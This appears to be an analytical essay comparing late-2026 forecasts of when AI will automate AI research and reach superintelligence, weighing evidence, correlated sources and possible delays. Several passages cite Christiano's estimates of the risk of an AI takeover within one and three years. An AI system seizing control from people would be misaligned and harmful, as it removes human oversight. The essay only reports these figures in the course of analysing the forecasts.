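Nothing about AI research changed in those few days. If the Federal Reserve had announced its decision two days earlier, the fund might have kept its shares, and Aschenbrenner might have looked like a genius while holding the same views on AGI. Damodaran concluded in August that the problem was the size of the positions, which conviction had made too large, rather than the bet on AI. Aschenbrenner had left himself almost no room to be early, which is a reason to be wary when he sounds sure about timing. He has since stopped borrowing and suspended short selling, according to Dina, so the fund can now survive being wrong by a month or a quarter.

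## How the dates compare with other forecasts

Several well-known forecasters had already brought their own dates forward in November when Aschenbrenner sent his letter on the 24th. Some gave dates for AI that can take over AI research, some for AI that matches or beats human experts in every field, and one for the automation of all work, so someone could expect the first in 2027 and the last in 2040 without contradiction. Several of the forecasters also assumed that nobody would deliberately slow AI development.

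### A superhuman AI researcher

The closest match to Aschenbrenner's date comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this milestone roughly as the point where a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. That is a little easier than making people unnecessary, because a lab might still do better with people and AI together than with AI alone.

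They estimated the date in several ways:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much AI helps staff, by their own reports | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the productivity gained from each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
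| Keep only the runs of their earlier model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Research taste is the skill of judging which experiments are worth running. The first method assumes no further acceleration, whereas Aschenbrenner's median forecast of three years of progress in 2027 requires a good deal of it. So if Lifland and colleagues are right about how fast taste has been improving, the researcher could arrive on time even if 2027 brings less progress than Aschenbrenner expects.

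The February date is the least convincing. In August, the most aggressive version of the forecasters' model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress as much as METR's findings imply. Keeping only the runs that match those findings therefore relies on combinations of assumptions that the forecasters had recently thought very unlikely. In the typical surviving run, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's tests, in which the AI models relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work. Lifland and colleagues reached no firm conclusion about why their forecasting model had been wrong.

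Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, reviewed their update and thought it went somewhat too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under 50%". If nobody slows down, Mowshowitz would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Part of the reasoning is that when a forecast assumes accelerating growth, a small change in the acceleration can move the date a long way.

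Patel now thinks AI that matches the best human AI researchers is a couple of years away, and possibly only a couple of months. Aschenbrenner's deadline falls near the middle of that range.

### Superintelligence

Lifland and colleagues also forecast "top-expert-dominating AI", which would be better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. They give it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, so at least some of them think this milestone, which is close to superintelligence, is more likely than not to arrive before the year Aschenbrenner names.

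On 6 November, Ajeya Cotra described an even faster path, writing that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. As a simplified example, suppose Anthropic's pace doubled over the past year and each further doubling takes the same amount of progress. Because the lab now works twice as fast, the next doubling would take six months, the one after that three months, and so on, so all the later doublings would fall within a year.

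But if each doubling takes a full year, as the last one did, the next twelve months would contain about 2.9 years of progress, almost exactly Aschenbrenner's median for 2027. Both paths start from METR's measurement and differ only in whether the doublings get shorter, which a single doubling can't show. Cotra's label for the extrapolation, "naive", is fair because it assumes no obstacles.

Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, recently joined OpenAI's board, and used to lead OpenAI's work on alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people intend. Christiano gave three lectures on AI risk in November, then gave an interview as a private citizen. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) summarizes the main forecast as a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year. Christiano expects automation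 to rapidly increase the quality and quantity of AI research labor, according to quotations in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

The press gave more attention to Christiano's estimates of the risk of an AI takeover, which aren't forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports the one-year figure. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) gives the three-year figure, which applies if the labs fail to take proactive steps. Dividing the 10% by the one-third doesn't show that Christiano expects 30% of superintelligences to take over, because only the one-third is conditional on nobody slowing down. Christiano thinks the risk would be significantly higher than 10% if the labs went ahead at full speed.

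Earlier in 2026, Patel would have guessed that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Patel now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. This forecast is more cautious than Aschenbrenner's because its date is later and because matching the best experts is a lower bar than far exceeding them.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is much more doubtful. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the other guest, gives more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040.

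Erdil still expects major advances in 2027, including AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and AI that can control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. Erdil's median is 2040, but a one-in-five chance within about two years is high for an event of this size. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that the world needs a plan either way.

The table groups these forecasts by milestone.

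| Milestone | Forecaster | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher | Aschenbrenner | End of 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Lifland and colleagues | Probably in 2027, if nobody slows down |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Mowshowitz | Less than 50% in 2027 |
| AI equal to the best human AI researchers | Patel | Within a couple of years |
| AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | Lifland and colleagues | 35–65% before 2028, if nobody slows down |
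| AI at least equal to the best experts in every field | Patel | By 2030 |
| AI more competent than any expert, through an intelligence explosion | Erdil | About 20% before 2029 |
| Superintelligence | Cotra | By about November 2027, if acceleration compounds |
| Superintelligence | Christiano | About one-third by November 2027, if nobody slows down |
| Superintelligence | Aschenbrenner | 2028 |
| Full automation | Erdil | Median of 2040 |

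Aschenbrenner's dates are early but not extreme. Lifland and colleagues expect the automated researcher in the same year he does. He may be more confident than Christiano that superintelligence will arrive in the next two years, but it's hard to tell because Aschenbrenner gives a date without a probability.

### How the AI Futures Project's dates moved

Kokotajlo and Lifland have better credentials for this kind of forecasting than most people. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says Kokotajlo's old blog post predicting the following years was close enough to events that a reader could mistake it for a garbled history. Lifland ranks first in a forecasting program run by the research organization RAND. Their dates have still shifted by years in both directions.

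When the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025, 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI in its team's forecasts, and their medians were somewhat later. That December, the project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than its earlier model had, largely because the team now expected less of a speed-up from AI before that point. In January 2026, Lifland's median for AI that dominates top experts was 2035.

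A check in February seemed to support the caution. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace in their scenario on quantitative measures. They later raised that figure to about 75%. At 65%, the period from automated coding to superintelligence would last from late 2027 to mid-2029.

The dates then moved earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Coding agents had improved faster than the three forecasters expected, and the model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo enough that he reduced the length of task he thought an AI must handle to qualify.

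In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their timelines only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, then gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Less than three months later, all of them expected one in 2027.

They deserve credit for publishing each change and for moving in both directions. But they were careful and used a detailed model, and their forecasts still moved by several years and then back within about twelve months, which shows how little the evidence constrains the date. Their November forecast could easily move again if the next measurement of Anthropic's progress is lower.

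### Many forecasts, one report

METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November. Cotra's extrapolation followed the next day, the AI Futures Project's update on the 10th, and Patel's essay on the 13th. Aschenbrenner based his estimate of the current speed-up on METR's assessment. The similar dates in these forecasts are not independent confirmation, because the forecasters were mostly drawing on the same document.

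Lifland and colleagues name the METR report as the biggest single influence on their new dates. Cotra's calculation starts from it, and Patel cites it first among the evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. Mowshowitz describes Christiano's new predictions as one of two prominent reactions to it. The report also influenced some people indirectly. For example, Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, cites Christiano's interview as a reason to expect transformative change sooner.

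Several of these forecasters also talk to each other. Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on Cotra's post before publication, and Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, helped Patel write the essay. These exchanges are normal and probably improved the work, but they also make the forecasters more likely to share mistakes.

Counting forecasts built on the same finding as separate evidence can inflate an estimate. Suppose someone starts with a 20% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and METR's finding is twice as likely if one is coming as if one isn't. The finding should raise their estimate to 33%. If they then read three more forecasts built on that finding and count each as new evidence of equal strength, their estimate rises to 80%, even though nothing new has happened to justify the increase.

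The revisions also depend on where the true figure falls in METR's range. If it is near the low end, AI is speeding up Anthropic's progress only about as much as Ryan Greenblatt had expected before the report, and the November revisions lose most of their justification.

Some of the evidence does not come from METR. Patel relies heavily on AI's success in mathematics, and Mowshowitz had shortened timelines months earlier because the labs were already describing a rapid acceleration. "Did you need three people from METR in order to believe" the labs, Mowshowitz asked. Mowshowitz also quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's automation data and projected that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. Todd's projection supports Aschenbrenner's curve without using METR's measurements,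 but it and METR's assessment both depend on data from Anthropic, so a problem with Anthropic's records or something unusual about the company could distort both.

Erdil also had the METR report and still found the evidence insufficient for high confidence in an explosion, so the longer forecasts can't be dismissed as outdated.

### Why some dates are so much later

Erdil and the others mainly disagree about the "software-only singularity", the idea that AI could keep improving itself by many orders of magnitude with a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data, by using them more efficiently. Christiano and Kokotajlo think this is fairly likely. Erdil gives it a 10–20% chance over the next three years.

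The software-only singularity that Erdil considers unlikely would be something like ten years of progress in six months, or 20 times the normal pace. Aschenbrenner's median for 2027 is three times the normal pace, so he could be right about 2027 even if Erdil is also right. The disagreement matters more for 2028, when Aschenbrenner's forecast requires AI to go from a superhuman researcher to superintelligence with little help from new kinds of hardware.

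Data is part of the same dispute. Today's models need far more examples than people do to learn a skill. Kokotajlo expects this weakness to "melt away relatively quickly" once AI research is fully automated, because the automated researchers will find better learning methods. Christiano argues that people could still have very little chance of competing with a system trained entirely inside a data center. If they are right, AI could become superhuman in research first and then learn law, medicine and management quickly. Erdil doubts how far efficiency gains can go with fixed resources, and if he is right, AI might need years of practice in the outside world to learn those fields. No experiment has settled this, since nobody has yet automated AI research.

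The choice of milestone explains some of the remaining gap. If full automation includes physical work, it requires building machines. The economist Ben Golub criticized Aschenbrenner's letter for giving too little weight to the cost and difficulty of deploying robots quickly. Even if Golub is right, his objection would not necessarily change the forecast date for an automated researcher.

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, divides the case for imminent superintelligence into claims that AI will automate AI research, that this will quickly produce systems far beyond human ability, and that those systems will transform the world soon afterward. Each claim combines a direction with a speed and a scale. Evidence that AI is taking over more research strongly supports the direction. It is much weaker evidence about whether the process takes one year or ten, which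 is most of what Aschenbrenner and Erdil disagree about.

### How wider groups of forecasters have done

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Only the leaders of AI companies tended to be too optimistic, and only slightly.

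Todd's comparison is about what AI could do after 18 months, so it doesn't give a date for AGI. But it weakens the argument that Aschenbrenner must be wrong because most people expect slower progress, since most people also expected slower progress last time.

Todd also offers the rule of thumb that when company leaders said something would happen in six months, it tended to take six to 18. Aschenbrenner isn't one of them, but he used to work at OpenAI and reasons much as they do. If the rule applied to him, the automated researcher he expects thirteen months after his letter would arrive between December 2027 and early 2030. The rule comes from a period when AI was doing much less of the research, so it may predict dates that are too late for the next few years. It may also predict dates that are too early if the last few percent of the work is unusually hard.

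### What could delay the dates from outside

Most of these forecasters hope their dates are wrong. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think the companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe. Christiano wants the labs to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft.

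Aschenbrenner's forecast is most vulnerable to a pause of that kind. In the simple model where chips and algorithms each supply half of normal progress, stopping all algorithmic progress for the whole of 2027 would leave half a year of normal progress. If algorithmic progress would otherwise have accelerated steadily from 2.5 to nine times its normal pace, even a pause starting in July would cut the year's total from about three years of progress to 1.4. Both results are below the low end of his range, which is two years of progress.

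A longer agreement could move the dates by much more. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project recommends but does not predict, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group published the scenario before the November update and now expects superintelligence sooner than the scenario's no-agreement date of 2030.

An agreement to pause would be hard to reach in time. Christiano worries that if a lab built a very powerful system and held it back for safety, someone would steal or leak the system or the methods behind it. A lab that expects this has less reason to wait. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause at all. Mowshowitz considers collective action a real possibility that would lengthen the timelines, but doesn't assume it will happen.

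Regulation could delay some of the developments Aschenbrenner predicts but not others. An automated researcher would work inside the lab, so rules about selling AI to hospitals or law firms would reduce revenue but do little to slow research. Requiring labs to publish safety reports would slow them somewhat. To delay the automated researcher by a year, a government would probably have to limit training runs, research on algorithms or the use of agents inside the labs.

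Funding problems could also delay AGI. Anthropic has committed to buying computing power worth about eleven times its $81 billion revenue run-rate, a gap that 凤凰网 reports doesn't trouble Aschenbrenner at all. If investors lost patience, Anthropic and the firms that build its data centers could have trouble paying for them. The labs have already ordered most of the chips they will use in 2027, so a funding crisis that year would probably slow progress more in 2028, when they would need the next generation of hardware. It could also slow progress in 2027 if data center companies failed before finishing the centers they had started.

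According to Sina Finance (2026), Elon Musk agreed with Aschenbrenner that superintelligence and robots will far surpass everything people do, but warned that exact timing is crucial for investment decisions when exponential growth swings so sharply. InternetUA's *Маск заявив, що штучний інтелект і роботи перевершать людей* (2026) reports Fortune's view that the remark could be read as doubt about Aschenbrenner's dates.

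Accounts of the letter mention no allowance for an agreed slowdown or new regulation, whereas the AI Futures Project explicitly makes its dates conditional on nobody slowing down. Aschenbrenner's dates are easier to defend with the same condition. Without it, he is also predicting that governments, labs and lenders will all let the work continue at full speed through 2028, and his 2024 predictions about governments were much less accurate than his predictions about AI.
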